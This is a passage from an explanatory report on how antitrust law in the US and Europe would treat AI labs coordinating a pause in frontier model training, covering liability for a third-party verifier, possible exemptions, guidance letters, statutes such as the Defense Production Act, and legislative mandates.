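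David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition. He would defend them as "ancillary" restraints, meaning restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have made their position harder to defend by talking about slowing down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks the labs could have emphasised joint work on safety procedures and described later releases as a consequence.

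Bergmayer's distinction would help the labs if they were really working on a shared safety problem and needed time to solve it. It would help much less if their emails showed that they had settled the length of the pause before looking for a safety project.

In Europe, the labs could ask for an exception the treaty allows. They would have to show that the agreement brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary, and that substantial competition remains. The last condition would be hard to meet if every leading lab stopped the same kind of training.

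A court would also consider how much the labs had agreed to give up. A two-month halt to one dangerous kind of experiment would be easier to justify than an indefinite delay of all new models. The verifier would be safer checking a limit that somebody else had set than helping the labs negotiate one, because AC-Treuhand's role as a mediator counted against the firm.

The labs might try to avoid a formal agreement by each announcing that it would pause if all the others did, much as Anthropic has made some of its restraint conditional on what competitors do. A lab is free to slow down on its own, but a series of matching offers, followed by private reports that everyone had complied, could look very much like an agreement. The consumers who sued in September already rely on such public statements.

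European law gives little protection to a verifier that sincerely believed the pause was lawful, even if its lawyers had said so. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a firm cannot escape a fine because a lawyer wrongly told it that its conduct was legal. Clearance from the authorities, if they were willing to give it, would therefore protect a verifier much better than a private lawyer's advice.

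### What a government could change

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have mostly replied that the companies don't need one for ordinary safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, a senior official at the department, said in September that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the public debate suggests.

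Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's November survey also opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In September, the department was considering guidance on AI safety.

Guidance would be enough for many versions of the first case, but it would leave some risk in the other two. It can only describe how an agency plans to use its own discretion, so states and private customers could still sue. Private plaintiffs who win under federal antitrust law normally receive three times their losses. If customers proved that an unlawful pause had cost them $100 million, the labs could owe $300 million, and a verifier found to have joined the conspiracy could be liable too.

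A statute could give stronger protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research and some work on technical standards, limits damages to actual losses for ventures that notify the government. Holland & Knight consider this only partial protection for agreements on the pace of AI development. The Defense Production Act goes further and gives firms a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The government used it in the 2020 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The Act is mainly meant to increase supplies for national defence and emergencies, so it is uncertain whether it could cover a pause in AI training.

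Congress could also set the limit itself. If a law banned a kind of training for six months, the labs would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement, and the verifier would be helping to enforce it. European courts accept a similar defence when national law leaves firms no real choice but to act as they did. Official encouragement is not enough, so a voluntary document such as the White House accord is unlikely to protect anyone.

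A mandate would have to cover the verifier's specific conduct. A law that requires audits does not by itself allow the auditor to send one lab's training schedule to another. A regulator could solve much of that problem by collecting the schedules itself and telling each lab only whether it had broken the rules. Rivals could then learn of a breach without seeing anyone's plans, if they trusted the regulator to report it.

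An American exemption would not bind the European Commission. If labs agreed in California to delay a model that they meant to sell in Paris, the Commission could still investigate them and their verifier. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand three times, although it was based in Zurich, outside the European Union.
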